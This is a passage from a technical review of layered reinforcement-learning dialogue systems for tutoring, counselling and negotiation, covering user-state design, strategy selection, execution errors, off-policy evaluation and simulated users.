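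The main measure of success was AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct reply than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Test data | Bayesian knowledge tracing | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| 153 dialogues with real pupils | 52.5% | 65.8% |
| 2,823 dialogues with pupils played by GPT-3.5 | 64.2% | 76.7% |

The language model has a clear lead on both sets. With real pupils, though, its plain accuracy was 58.0%, compared with 57.8% for always predicting the more common outcome. The real dialogues were few and short, with four or five labelled turns each, so the amount of data may explain part of the gap between the two rows. Simulated pupils may also be easier to predict than children.

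In one published example, a pupil correctly works out the length of a line segment, and the tutor then asks for the point that divides it in a given ratio. The model's estimate of the pupil's skill at dividing a segment falls from 0.62 to 0.35. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that it falls because the new question is harder, and the pupil does get it wrong. The estimate is therefore a good forecast of the next reply but a poor measure of mastery, since a harder question doesn't reduce what the pupil knows. A policy that treated the drop as forgetting might reteach something the pupil already knew. According to Adak and colleagues, Huang and colleagues have since addressed this by linking the evidence from dialogue to separate measures of the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty.

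A working tutor would also need a different labelling procedure, because GPT-4o labelled each turn with access to the complete dialogue, including later remarks that a working tutor wouldn't have yet.

### A belief about readiness to change

Skill probabilities don't help with a smoker who knows the risks but doesn't want to quit. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes PUMA, a system for motivational interviewing, which is a style of counselling that draws out the client's own reasons to change. PUMA's user state is one of three stages. In *precontemplation*, the client denies or downplays the problem. In *contemplation*, the client admits some of the problem but has no concrete next step. In *preparation*, the client names a concrete next step.

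On paper, PUMA keeps a belief over these stages and a model of the client with two parts. The transition model gives the probability of each next stage after a given stage and action, and the observation model gives the probability of a reply from a client at a given stage. After each reply o, the system chooses the new belief q over stages s that minimises a quantity called *variational free energy*:

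KL(q ‖ predicted belief) − E_q[log P(o | s)]

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the new belief moves away from what the transition model predicted. The second favours stages that make the reply likely. If q can be any distribution over the stages, the q that minimises the expression is exactly the one Bayes' rule gives.

PUMA chooses the action with the lowest *expected free energy*, which is a weighted sum of the uncertainty about the client that will probably remain after the next reply and a penalty for replies that are far from what the counsellor hopes to hear. The published settings weight the uncertainty 0.4 and the penalty 0.6. Suppose an open question would leave an uncertainty of 0.33 and has an expected penalty of 1.2, while giving information would leave 0.67 and has an expected penalty of 1.0. The question scores 0.85 and the information 0.87, so the system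 asks the question. Once the client's stage is nearly certain, both uncertainties are close to zero and the scores become about 0.72 and 0.60, so the system gives the information.

The derivation drops the term for the uncertainty that the model predicts before the reply arrives, on the assumption that this term barely differs between actions. If it does differ, the formula can favour an action that makes the client predictable over one that would draw an informative reply.

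The running system follows the mathematics only loosely, using fixed prompts to a language model with 8 billion parameters. The transition and observation models are lists of short written rules, which the language model adds to, changes or deletes as the conversation goes on. To choose an action, the language model uses the current stage and these rules to pick which of 17 kinds of counselling move it judges would best combine learning about the patient with moving the patient toward change. It isn't asked to calculate expected free energy.

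Luo and colleagues tested PUMA on CAMI, a set of 38 client profiles with annotated counselling sessions. Because recorded clients can't react to a new counsellor, they built a simulated client from the profiles and started each conversation in precontemplation. These are the results with the Qwen3-8B model:

| Counsellor | Average number of stages gained | Clients reaching preparation | Average turns |
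|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system (DIIR) | 1.07 | 52.0% | 13.1 |
| PUMA without its client model and action planning | 1.35 | 55.2% | not reported |
| PUMA | 1.62 | 75.9% | 12.2 |

PUMA's lead is large, and it was similar with a Llama model. About half of the gain in stages over DIIR remains without the client model and the planning, so something else in the system accounts for that half. Removing any one of the belief prediction, the client model's input or the action selection gave 62.1%. These percentages fit a test set of 29 clients, where 75.9% is 22 clients and 62.1% is 18, so the difference in each comparison is about four clients.

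The simulated client also shows how a sensible state can fail the exact standard. The client leaves precontemplation once the counsellor has touched on 30% of the beliefs, motives and acceptable plans in its profile, and it reaches preparation when a hidden readiness score passes a threshold. Of two clients in contemplation, one may therefore be one remark away from the next stage and the other ten. The stage label alone doesn't satisfy the next-state condition, although PUMA's written rules and memory of the conversation may supply some of what is missing. Luo and colleagues don't treat the simulated results as evidence of clinical effectiveness.

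On recorded sessions, PUMA identified the client's current stage in 68.9% of 427 turns, compared with 66.7% for a long prompt with no explicit belief. It predicted the next stage correctly in 71.7%. Clients often stay in the same stage for several turns, so a rule that always predicts no change might also do well, but that comparison is missing. AnnoMI, a collection of 133 real counselling transcripts, provides better evidence. The task there was to classify whether the client was speaking for change, against it or neither. PUMA predicted the next label correctly 53.2% of the time, compared with 43.0% for the better of two long-prompt systems.

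### States learned from data

A designer can also let training determine what the state contains. For example, a recurrent network can read the conversation turn by turn and update a vector of numbers that serves as the state. Training can then aim to reduce ε and δ by including the squared errors in predicting the reward and the next state in the loss. Sinha and Mahajan report that including these errors clearly improved two kinds of reinforcement learning in the larger grid-world puzzles they tested. It made no measurable difference to a third kind, in which the value estimator has access to the true state during training.

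The state can also be a short text. In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to maintain its own notes while working on tasks such as heating milk in a simulated household. At each step, the model decides whether to keep the latest observation, describes its progress and picks the next action. It then works from these notes instead of the full history. The notes also list the actions it has already tried at the current stage. Another language model produced the training labels by marking which actions and observations mattered in successful attempts.

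Across eight environments, PABU completed 81.0% of tasks, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier system. Most of that lead probably comes from better actions in the training data rather than from the notes. On the household tasks, a model with the full history succeeded 48.5% of the time. This rose to 84.5% after Jiang and colleagues replaced unhelpful actions in its training data with better ones. Using notes instead of the history, with the same improved actions, raised it to 90.0% and halved the amount of text the model had to read.

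A summary can beat the full history, even though it contains less information, because a model with limited training data would otherwise have to learn which parts of the history matter. A good summary has already selected them. Earlier observations also matter more in some tasks than in others. The household tasks hardly needed them, whereas the word-guessing game Wordle was impossible to play well without them.

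None of these tasks involved a person. The environment's output shows whether the milk is hot, but notes on a pupil's progress would look the same whether the pupil had understood a step or copied it.

### Testing a state

**Agreement with human labels.** Two or more people should label a sample of turns independently, so that their agreement with each other provides a baseline for judging the software's score. In a study by Scarlatos and colleagues, maths teachers accepted 93% of GPT-4o's judgements of correctness. The teachers agreed with each other on 84% of verdicts, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.18, because nearly all the verdicts were positive. The sample should therefore include plenty of difficult and wrong cases. Human labellers also see only the transcript, so a separate test question is better evidence of a user's knowledge than another reader's opinion.

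**Calibration.** Of all the turns where the system estimates a 70% chance of a correct reply, about 70% should turn out correct. AUC can't detect poor calibration, because it depends only on how the estimates are ranked, and halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged. But poor calibration can change the policy's choices. In the earlier worked example, explaining at once was the better choice only if its chance of success was above 72.5%. If a tutor's estimates were ten points too high, it would start explaining when the true chance was only 62.5%.

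The most direct way to check the two conditions is to train two models to predict the reward and the next state. One receives the current state and action, and the other also receives the conversation. If the second does clearly better on new conversations, the state omits relevant information. The results need to be broken down by action, or the tutor's most frequent action will dominate the average. The baselines should include a rule that predicts no change.

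**Effect on the action.** A state can pass all of these tests and still make no difference to what the system does. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, only nine combined a learner state, an action that depended on it, an explicit teaching policy and a measured outcome. They also cite Borchers and Shou (2025), who found that language models responded only weakly to pupils' errors and to information about skills where the teaching should have adapted. In a layered design the policy has to use the state, but it may rely almost entirely on one feature, such as the turn number. A team can check for this by giving the policy the state of a different user at the same point in the conversation. If the action rarely changes, the rest of the state has little effect on it.

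**Adding history to the policy.** The last test is to train a second policy on the same records, with the same actions and generator, but with more of the conversation in its input, such as the previous three states or a numerical encoding of the last few messages. If this policy gets a higher return with new users, the original state left out something that matters for control, and the team can add pieces of history one at a time to identify it. If the return is no higher, the state may be sufficient, or there may be too few records for the policy to learn from the extra input. Repeating the comparison with twice as much data helps distinguish these cases, because the second policy should start to get a higher return if it only lacked examples.

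## Choosing the high-level actions and getting the language model to carry them out

The policy can choose only among the actions its designer has made available, however well the user state describes a pupil. Nam and colleagues gave their tutor four actions, each with an English name. A designer can instead let training find the actions in recorded conversations, or replace the list with a vector, a row of numbers that can each take any value. Names are easier to read and to pass from one language model to another, while vectors can represent differences that nobody has named. Both kinds of action have an effect only if the language model carries them out.

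### Named strategies

Deng and colleagues train their planner, PPDPP, in two phases. In the first, RoBERTa reads recorded dialogues and learns to predict the strategy that a human annotator assigned to each next reply. In the second, the planner practises in simulated conversations, where each turn has three steps:

1. The planner picks a strategy, such as "propose a counter price", which becomes the instruction "Please propose a new price or a new price range."
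2. ChatGPT, playing the agent, receives the instruction and the conversation and writes one short reply.
3. A second copy of ChatGPT answers as the user, and a third judges ten times whether the agent has reached its goal. The average of the ten verdicts decides whether the conversation ends.

A conversation also ends after eight turns. The algorithm then makes each chosen strategy more or less likely in similar conversations, depending on the rewards that followed it. This policy gradient method changes only RoBERTa's weights. The second phase takes 1,000 conversations.

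| Agent | Bargaining: deals reached | Bargaining: price score | Emotional support: success | Translation tutoring: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with a plain prompt | 38.3% | 0.16 | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| With a planner trained by imitation only | 66.5% | 0.23 | 73.1% | 79.7% |
| With a planner trained in both phases | 61.2% | 0.34 | 84.6% | 84.1% |

The agent plays the buyer, and the price score measures where the final price falls between the seller's target (0) and the buyer's (1). A failed negotiation scores 0. Imitation produced many more deals, and practice then led to better prices but fewer deals. In emotional support, imitation alone did worse than a plain prompt, perhaps because people's problems vary more than translation exercises do.

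The planner selects the action of naming a new price, but ChatGPT sets the price itself, which is most of the decision in bargaining. When Deng and colleagues instead used the open models Vicuna and LLaMA-2 as generators, the agent got better prices but closed fewer deals. They suggest that ChatGPT compromises more readily. The same list of strategies can therefore produce a different bargaining style with each generator.

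### Strategies found in recorded conversations

Listing strategies by hand takes expert effort and may leave out useful ones. In *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues*, He, Liao and colleagues (2024) therefore extract strategies from the dialogues. Their system, LDPP, does this with a variant of the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it from the compressed form.

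LDPP starts with a codebook of 24 vectors that have no meaning yet. An encoder reads a recorded reply and gives each vector a weight, and the weighted sum becomes the reply's strategy. A small adapter network turns this sum into eight artificial tokens, which a language model with fixed weights receives along with the preceding conversation. Training adjusts the encoder, codebook and adapter to reduce the model's errors in reproducing the recorded reply. The conversation already reveals the topic, so the strategy vector helps most when it carries something the conversation leaves open, such as whether the therapist comforts or advises.

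In live use there is no reply to encode, so LDPP needs a planner that works from the conversation alone. This planner first learns to predict the weights that the encoder assigned to the next recorded reply, skipping turns with low rewards. It then trains further with implicit Q-learning, an offline method. The method estimates the value Q of the recorded strategy and the value V of the situation, and multiplies each example's influence by

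exp(τ · (Q − V))

With τ = 1, a strategy that is 0.5 better than usual for its situation gets a weight of 1.65, and one that is 0.5 worse gets 0.61. So the planner imitates better decisions more strongly, without estimating the value of strategies that aren't in the data. The adapter trains on the recorded replies with similar weights, which improves the wording too.

With a language model of 1.8 billion parameters, LDPP succeeded in 90.3% of simulated emotional-support conversations, compared with 61.3% for the same model with a plain prompt and 55.8% with PPDPP, Deng and colleagues' planner. Without its final training stage, LDPP reached only 62.3%, so finding strategies in the data did little until training also took outcomes into account. The comparison with PPDPP, which uses named strategies, doesn't isolate the effect of the strategies, because LDPP also trains an adapter for its generator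 and PPDPP doesn't. In a persuasion task, LDPP's lead over PPDPP was smaller, 79.5% to 74.5%.

The discovered strategies are vectors with no names. He and colleagues found that the replies closest to each vector were similar in meaning, but they leave a proper explanation to future work. They also noticed that LDPP rarely asked patients for details and gave suggestions soon after hearing the problem. If the strategies had been named, counting how often the action "question" was chosen would have revealed this.

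### A vector instead of a list

*Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) doesn't use a codebook either. It summarizes the conversation so far with the language model's final-layer vector for the last token, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B. A small planner network maps this vector to an action of 64 numbers. A matrix then expands the action into two vectors, each the size of one of the model's token embeddings, which go in front of the conversation. The model generates its reply as if the text began with two extra tokens, although these vectors don't match any real words.

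This design compresses the action but not the state, so the planner receives the model's full summary vector instead of a few features of the user.

An untrained planner would produce a random prefix, which could spoil the model's writing. Li and colleagues therefore begin with *self-cloning*. They record the unsteered model's conversations, then train the planner and the matrix together until the model with its prefix assigns high probability to its own recorded replies. This step doesn't improve the replies, but it gives the planner a working control. Self-cloning kept the original score of 3.24 when the two tokens came first, but the score fell to 2.72 when they came last.

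Reinforcement learning then trains the planner while the matrix stays fixed. The researchers collected 10,000 three-round conversations, adding random noise to the 64 numbers so that the replies varied. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from the summary vector and the action. Because the action is continuous, the algorithm can calculate how to change each of the 64 numbers slightly to raise the predicted return, and it adjusts the planner in that direction. An imitation term keeps the planner's actions close to those in the data, which serves the same purpose as the penalty in conservative Q-learning.

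The test was Sotopia, a set of 450 simulated social situations such as dividing shared property. GPT-4 scored each conversation on seven dimensions, including whether the agent reached its goal and kept its secrets. Steering raised Llama-2-7B's score from 3.24 to 3.59, while GPT-4 in the same role scored 3.53. Each score has a standard error of about 0.14, so the lead over GPT-4 could easily be due to chance, and the gain over the unsteered model is a little under two standard errors of the difference. Both models are now far out of date, but the experiment is still evidence that 64 numbers per turn may be enough to change how a conversation goes.

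The more recent *PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines vectors with named actions. It learns vectors for seven tutoring moves, such as giving a hint or asking pupils to justify a step, and adds a move's vectors to the internal activity of a 9-billion-parameter model at twelve of its layers. During training, the model writes replies under the current vectors, and a judge model labels the move in each reply. Training then adjusts the vectors to make replies with the intended move more likely than the others, with extra weight on the moves that most often appear in its place. PIVOT has no policy that picks the move. In a study, 30 teachers set the strengths of the moves with sliders.

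Both vector methods need access to the language model's internals, but named strategies also work with models available only through a web service. In *AdaTutor*, Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026) trained a small tutor to choose among six strategies, then passed only the strategy's name to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote the replies. After five turns, simulated students had solved 89.9% of the problems, compared with at most 82.6% when GPT-4.1-mini used one strategy throughout. They solved 87.9% when GPT-4.1-mini chose the strategies itself, which is within the margin of error of the small tutor's result.

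### How many actions to allow

Suppose the generator carries out "encourage" in two ways, equally often. When it points out what the pupil has done correctly, the pupil goes on to solve the problem 70% of the time. When it writes "You can do it!", the pupil succeeds 30% of the time. The policy's estimate for "encourage" is therefore 50%. If "instruct" succeeds 60% of the time, the policy will choose it, even though pointing out what the pupil has done correctly is the best reply available. Ma and colleagues measure this loss by the variance within the label, which is 0.04 here.

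Splitting the label in two solves the problem if there is enough data. Suppose the records contain 400 turns in similar states, spread evenly over the labels. With four labels, each has 100 examples, and an estimated success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 16 labels, each has 25 examples and the error is 10 points. With 64 labels, each has about six and the error is 20 points. A true difference between 60% and 70% is then hard to detect, and the policy will tend to pick whichever label happened to do well in its six examples.

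The 50% success rate also depends on the generator. If a better model wrote the specific praise nine times out of ten, "encourage" would succeed 66% of the time and beat "instruct" without any change to the list. A policy trained on one model's replies can be wrong for another, so a team that replaces its generator should re-estimate the action values.

Petukhova and Kochmar (2025), in *Intent Matters*, tested a finer list of moves on MathDial, a set of dialogues between teachers and simulated pupils. MathDial labels each teacher's turn with one of four moves, which they split into eleven. For example, "telling" became "revealing strategy" and "revealing answer". They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with each set of labels. Four annotators compared 30 pairs of replies and preferred the eleven-label model in 17, with only fair agreement. The experiment also favoured the longer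 list, because the labels came from the real teacher's next reply. A working policy would have to predict the label, which is harder with eleven options than with four.

LDPP did best with a moderate number of strategies, but the differences were small. The average final reward was 0.65 with 12 codebook vectors, 0.68 with 18 and 0.63 with 24. With 24 vectors, enlarging the adapter from four layers to six raised the reward to 0.72. The generator's ability to follow a strategy therefore mattered more than the number of strategies.

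Wording also matters less when the strategies differ greatly. Ambati and colleagues compared their trained tutor's choices with those of a prompted tutor, using the same ready-made reply for each strategy. On grade-school mathematics problems, the trained tutor's choices led simulated students to correct 37.0% of their wrong answers after one turn, compared with 2.9% for the prompted tutor's choices. Letting the trained tutor write its own replies added only 2.1 points. In science, its choices added 13.8 points and its own wording another 7.9. Worked examples explain much of the result in mathematics. A tutor that always gave a worked example reached 66.4% after five turns, while one that always gave hints reached 8.4%.

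One label per turn can also be too few. Petukhova and Kochmar quote a teacher's turn that acknowledges the pupil, redirects attention to whole pies, offers a comparison with a birthday cake and asks for another method. MathDial labels the whole turn "probing". *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (2025) finds that turns in emotional support also combine strategies. One remedy is to let the policy choose a short sequence of actions. The counselling system MI-Evoke, described in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026), selects one or two of nine codes in order, such as a reflection followed by a question. If the two codes must differ, the policy has 81 possible actions instead of nine, and data is again too scarce.

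### When the reply does something else

An execution error occurs when the generated reply doesn't carry out the high-level action the policy chose. For example, the policy may choose "ask a question" and the generator may write, "Remember that you need the total distance, which is 120. Does that make sense?" This reply ends with a question but works as an explanation. Action labels should therefore describe what a reply is meant to achieve rather than its surface form. *TACT* (2026) defines its 13 strategies for English tutoring this way.

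Such errors change an action's value. In the earlier invented Q-value example, asking was worth 0.45 and instructing −0.2. If the generator instructs in 30% of the cases where the policy chose to ask, the value of choosing to ask falls to 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × (−0.2), or 0.255. A policy trained on labelled records, like Nam and colleagues', doesn't account for this, because the labels describe what the recorded tutor actually did. PPDPP's training includes the effect of these errors, because the policy's choices pass through the generator before the rewards arrive. But a designer who looks only at the results may conclude that questions don't work, when the generator often failed to ask them.

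To measure execution error, a team can collect replies for every action, including rare ones, and show each to a rater who sees the conversation but not the requested action. The rater can be a person or a classifier. A *confusion table* then compares what the policy requested with what the rater recovered. Here is an invented one, with 100 replies per action:

| Requested action | Rated "instruct" | Rated "encourage" | Rated "refocus" | Rated "ask" |
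|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 88 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Encourage | 15 | 60 | 3 | 22 |
| Refocus | 4 | 10 | 76 | 10 |
| Ask | 12 | 1 | 1 | 86 |

Overall, 77.5% of the replies match the request. If the policy asks on 70% of turns, instructs on 20% and uses each of the other actions on 5%, the match rate in practice is 84.6%. A single figure doesn't show that "encourage" produces something else in 40% of cases, most often a question. *Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought Elicits Daily Conversation in Large Language Models* (2025) rates the match between reply and strategy from 1 to 5, which captures partial matches but also doesn't show which action replaced the intended one. If replies often combine strategies, the rater should list all of them, as the judge model does in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025), and mark the main one.

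The table needs two baselines. One is the generator's behaviour without any instruction. If it asks a question in 80% of its replies anyway, a match rate of 86% for "ask" shows little control. The other is the rater's own accuracy. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a study of language models playing poker, the models carried out their stated decisions almost perfectly, but errors in the software that extracted those decisions from free text sometimes made it look as though they hadn't.

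Recent measurements of how reliably language models carry out a requested action range from nearly perfect to very poor. Ambati and colleagues requested each of their six strategies 30 times from a 7-billion-parameter model. A judge model that wasn't shown the requests found the requested strategy in 96.1% of the 180 replies, and found it to be the main approach in 92.8%. The other 13 replies had a different main approach. The published totals don't rule out that all 13 were for the same strategy, which would mean a 43% failure rate for that strategy.

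In the full confusion tables published by Fawzi and colleagues, only 48% of the replies steered towards "feedback" (judging an answer and adding nothing) were feedback at a steering strength of 1.0. Many also contained a hint or an explanation. At a strength of 1.5, the rate rose to 72%, and four other moves exceeded 95%. Subtracting a little of the vectors for the moves most often confused with feedback had about the same effect as the extra strength. Beyond a strength of 2.0, relevance and fluency dropped sharply. The judge model agreed closely with human labels on 160 replies, but it also selected the training examples, so the vectors may score well partly because of its mistakes.

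Instructions can also fail almost completely for one action while working for others. *When Roles Fail* (2026) assigned language models critical, balanced or charitable roles in analysing political statements, and a classifier predicted the role from the text. It was right 89% of the time for the balanced role, played by GPT-5.2, but only 10% of the time for the charitable role, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is well below the 33% expected from guessing, because the charitable role produced critical texts. Since each role was played by a different model, the result may reflect the model as well as the role. A tutor might show the same pattern with an action that goes against the generator's training, such as withholding an answer the pupil has asked for.

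The layered design gives the generator one new instruction per turn instead of a plan to remember, which may be an advantage. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that agents using a common planning method kept to the structure of their own plan in only 22% to 45% of attempts, and did worse with longer plans, though the tasks weren't conversations.

A confusion table can also show that the list of actions needs to change. Under two of PPDPP's instructions for emotional support, the therapist acknowledges the patient's feelings, in one case by paraphrasing the situation. A blind rater would probably confuse the resulting replies, though Deng and colleagues didn't test this. If a rater can't tell two actions apart and their outcomes are similar, merging them gives the policy more data per label. If their effects differ, clearer instructions or examples are a better remedy.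 The software can also check each reply and generate another when the label is wrong, but the same conversation may well cause the same error again.

Even a perfect match rate doesn't guarantee a good reply. Ambati and colleagues show two tutors using the same strategy, breaking the next step into smaller ones, with a student who has confused the total in an account with the interest earned. One tutor addresses that confusion, while the other goes back over an earlier calculation. Both replies would count as correct in a confusion table, and the difference would show only in what the student does next.

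## Training on records, simulated users or real users

A policy learns the value of an action from what users do afterwards. Developers can take that evidence from recorded conversations, simulated users or real users, and many combine them. Recorded conversations show only what followed the actions taken in them. A simulated user can respond to any action as often as training requires, but may be more agreeable or consistent than a person. Real users provide the most relevant evidence, but slowly, and a half-trained policy may teach or counsel some of them badly.

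### Estimating a policy's return from old records

Before a new policy talks to anyone, its developers want to know how well it will do. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's return from conversations that a different policy conducted. The usual method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded conversations that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For each turn, the software divides the new policy's probability of the recorded action by the old policy's probability of it. Multiplying these ratios over all the turns of conversation i gives its weight wᵢ. If Rᵢ is that conversation's return, then

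estimated return = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a tutor had ten one-turn conversations, chose at random between asking a question and explaining, and did each five times. Four pupils succeeded after a question and two after an explanation. A new policy would ask 80% of the time, so each question gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and each explanation gets 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The new policy's estimated success rate is (4 × 1.6 + 2 × 0.4) / 10 = 72%, compared with 60% in the records.

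Longer conversations make the estimate unreliable because the ratios are multiplied together. A few conversations can end up with nearly all the weight, so the estimate depends mostly on how those few turned out. The *effective sample size*, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², is the number of equally weighted conversations that would be about as informative. The figures below assume 3,000 recorded conversations and an old policy that chose each of four actions 25% of the time.

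| New policy's probability of its preferred action | Effective sample, 5 turns | Effective sample, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (same as the old policy) | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 40% | about 1,700 | about 970 |
| 70% | about 77 | about 2 |
| 100% | about 3 | usually none |

In the last row, a conversation counts only if the old policy made the same choice as the new policy on every turn. About one in a million ten-turn conversations meets this condition.

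With the layered design, each turn contributes only one probability ratio if the same generator writes the replies under both policies, because the probabilities of the wording cancel out. With end-to-end training, the ratios are multiplied over every token, so the effective sample usually shrinks much faster. The layered design loses this advantage if the team also changes the generator.

The method also requires the old policy's probabilities. Software can log them if the old policy drew its actions at random, but for a human tutor or a prompted language model someone has to estimate them. If the old tutor reacted to something the user state omits, the weights are wrong even when the effective sample size is large. Q-values provide another estimate that avoids multiplying ratios, but aliasing and missing actions distort them too.

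Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, used importance sampling to choose a policy for a children's maths activity about volume. They compared 108 training set-ups on ten random splits of their records, training on half the children each time and estimating the return on the other half. Some set-ups included a penalty linked to the effective sample size, to keep the new policy close to the old one. Behavioural cloning performed best, which may mean that imitation was the best approach or that a few hundred conversations were too few for a more ambitious method.

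### Simulated users are too polite and too predictable

A simulator removes the problem of missing actions, because the policy can try any action. Most simulators are language models told to play a user, and they behave differently from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared them with real customers in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Another simulator included nearly twice as many identifying details per turn. An agent that practises on such users seldom has to deal with a vague or annoyed one, so its test results may overstate how well it would do with real people.

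*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. The simulators missed some real behaviours and produced others that real users didn't show. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour was a first step towards closing the gap.

The effect on training is harder to measure, because it requires training against several simulators and then testing with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this with end-to-end training in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had written to chatbots.

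In a study, 283 participants preferred the assistant trained against the role-playing simulator to the untrained one only 51% of the time, even though training had raised its reward. They preferred the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58% of the time. Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrow range of conversations that a role-playing model produces. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, so the same reply can lead to many different next turns.

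A benchmark built from real conversations allowed them to compare more simulators:

| Simulated user during training | Wins over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% |
| The same, with real opening messages | 59.9% |
| The same, with varied personas as well | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% |

Replacing the role-playing model with one of 32 billion parameters barely helped (63.3%), but a fine-tuned simulator of that size raised the figure to 75.0%. Assistants trained against role-playing simulators also did much worse when paired with the fine-tuned one, while those trained against the fine-tuned simulator did only slightly worse with role-playing ones. A team without access to real users can therefore learn something by testing its policy on a simulator that wasn't used in training.

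A policy with four actions has fewer ways to exploit flaws in a simulator than a model that chooses every word. It can still learn to prefer the wrong action, for example if hints always help simulated pupils but real pupils ignore them. For this reason, Adak and colleagues want simulated pupils to match real ones both in what they write and in how they change after different tutor actions. They also warn of simulators that produce fake confusion or reveal knowledge the pupil shouldn't have, and of judges that share the simulator's biases. These faults usually make the tutor look better than it is.

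### Limiting how much one reply can change a simulated user

Cog-Sim, a simulator Ma and colleagues published in September 2026, uses explicit rules to address excessive agreeableness. Each simulated user has a fixed profile and a changing state. The state holds up to four beliefs, three desires and three intentions, each with a strength from 0 to 4. It also holds an emotion, with numbers for how pleasant and how intense it is.

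After each reply from the agent, a classifier labels the reply as an attempt to influence the user, a request for information or social talk. Any reply can change the user's emotion, but only an attempt to influence can change the user's beliefs, desires and intentions. For each such attempt, a language model rates the argument's relevance and quality, the strength of superficial cues such as the speaker's authority, and the distance between the argument and the user's current view. Low, medium and high ratings become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

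Suppose a persuader tells a potential donor that a charity publishes audited accounts. The argument rates high (0.8) for both relevance and quality, the superficial cues rate medium (0.5), and the donor's tendency to think things through is 0.6. The score for careful thought is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.384, and the score for reacting to cues is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Because the score for careful thought is larger, the simulator treats the donor as weighing the argument itself.

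The distance then determines whether the donor accepts the argument, rejects it or stays undecided. If this donor accepts arguments at distances up to 0.3 and rejects them from 0.7, a distance of 0.5 leaves the donor undecided. When a careful donor is undecided, one reply can change a belief by at most 0.4, a desire by 0.2 and an intention by 0.3. If the donor had accepted the argument, these limits would be 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8. The language model might propose raising the undecided donor's intention to donate from 1 to 3, but the software would raise it only to 1.3.

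The software can also save this state and restore it later, so researchers can try two replies on the same user in the same state, which is not possible with records or live trials.

The rules draw on two psychological theories of persuasion, but Ma and colleagues leave calibration on human data to future work. Under these rules, a motivational interviewer's open question would not change the client's beliefs unless the classifier counted it as an attempt to influence. A policy trained on Cog-Sim could therefore undervalue such questions.

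To validate the simulator, Ma and colleagues gave it inputs of increasing strength. For each of three tasks, they saved 100 starting states and tried four levels of input from each, with two wordings per level. In emotional support and donation, the inputs ranged from weak evidence to relevant evidence and practical proposals. In bargaining, the buyer either made no offer or offered 95%, 98–99% or 100% of the asking price. A language model rated how far the user had moved on a scale from 0 to 3.

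| Task | Weakest input | Strongest input |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Donation | 1.12 | 1.87 |
| Bargaining | 0.23 | 2.01 |

The average rose at every level in all three tasks. Three prompt-only simulators changed less between the weakest and strongest inputs in the first two tasks. In bargaining, they changed sharply only at the full price, whereas Cog-Sim also responded to the offers in between.

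This shows that the rules work as designed, since the limits make a gradual response likely, but the test included no human responses or human judges, so it doesn't show that people move by similar amounts. A language model also judged Cog-Sim more natural than each of the three alternatives in every task. In bargaining, though, its ratings showed no clear difference in consistency, which is one of the qualities an explicit state should improve.

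### Simulating a pupil from past work

Records of real pupils, unlike rules, provide a standard for judging simulated pupils. Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Am I?*, collected 1,775 conversations with human tutors and 66,705 answers to maths questions from 670 pupils on a learning platform. The task was to predict a pupil's next message from the current conversation and the pupil's earlier work.

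One model reads the pupil's eight latest answers and three latest conversations and writes a profile covering mastery of each skill, how it is changing, misconceptions, typical behaviour in conversation and writing style. A second model uses the profile to write the pupil's next message. During training, the researchers also generated messages from the profiles of pupils with different skills, and taught the second model to prefer the real pupil's message. They then rewarded the first model for profiles that made the real messages more probable. In one case, the profile written before training listed no recurring misconception, but the one written after training included the pupil's unstable grasp of square numbers.

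| Simulator | Same kind of message | Same correctness | Same mistake, when the pupil made one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted with the pupil's history | 49.5% | 46.6% | 9.4% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, trained without history | 58.6% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| The same, trained with raw history | 60.2% | 47.9% | 11.1% |
| The same, trained with profiles | 64.4% | 51.6% | 14.9% |

Giving a simulator the pupil's history makes it more accurate, and a small model trained on pupils' messages imitates them better than a much stronger model that is only prompted. But even the best simulator reproduced a pupil's mistake only about one time in seven, so a tutor trained with it would often be correcting misconceptions that the real pupil doesn't have.

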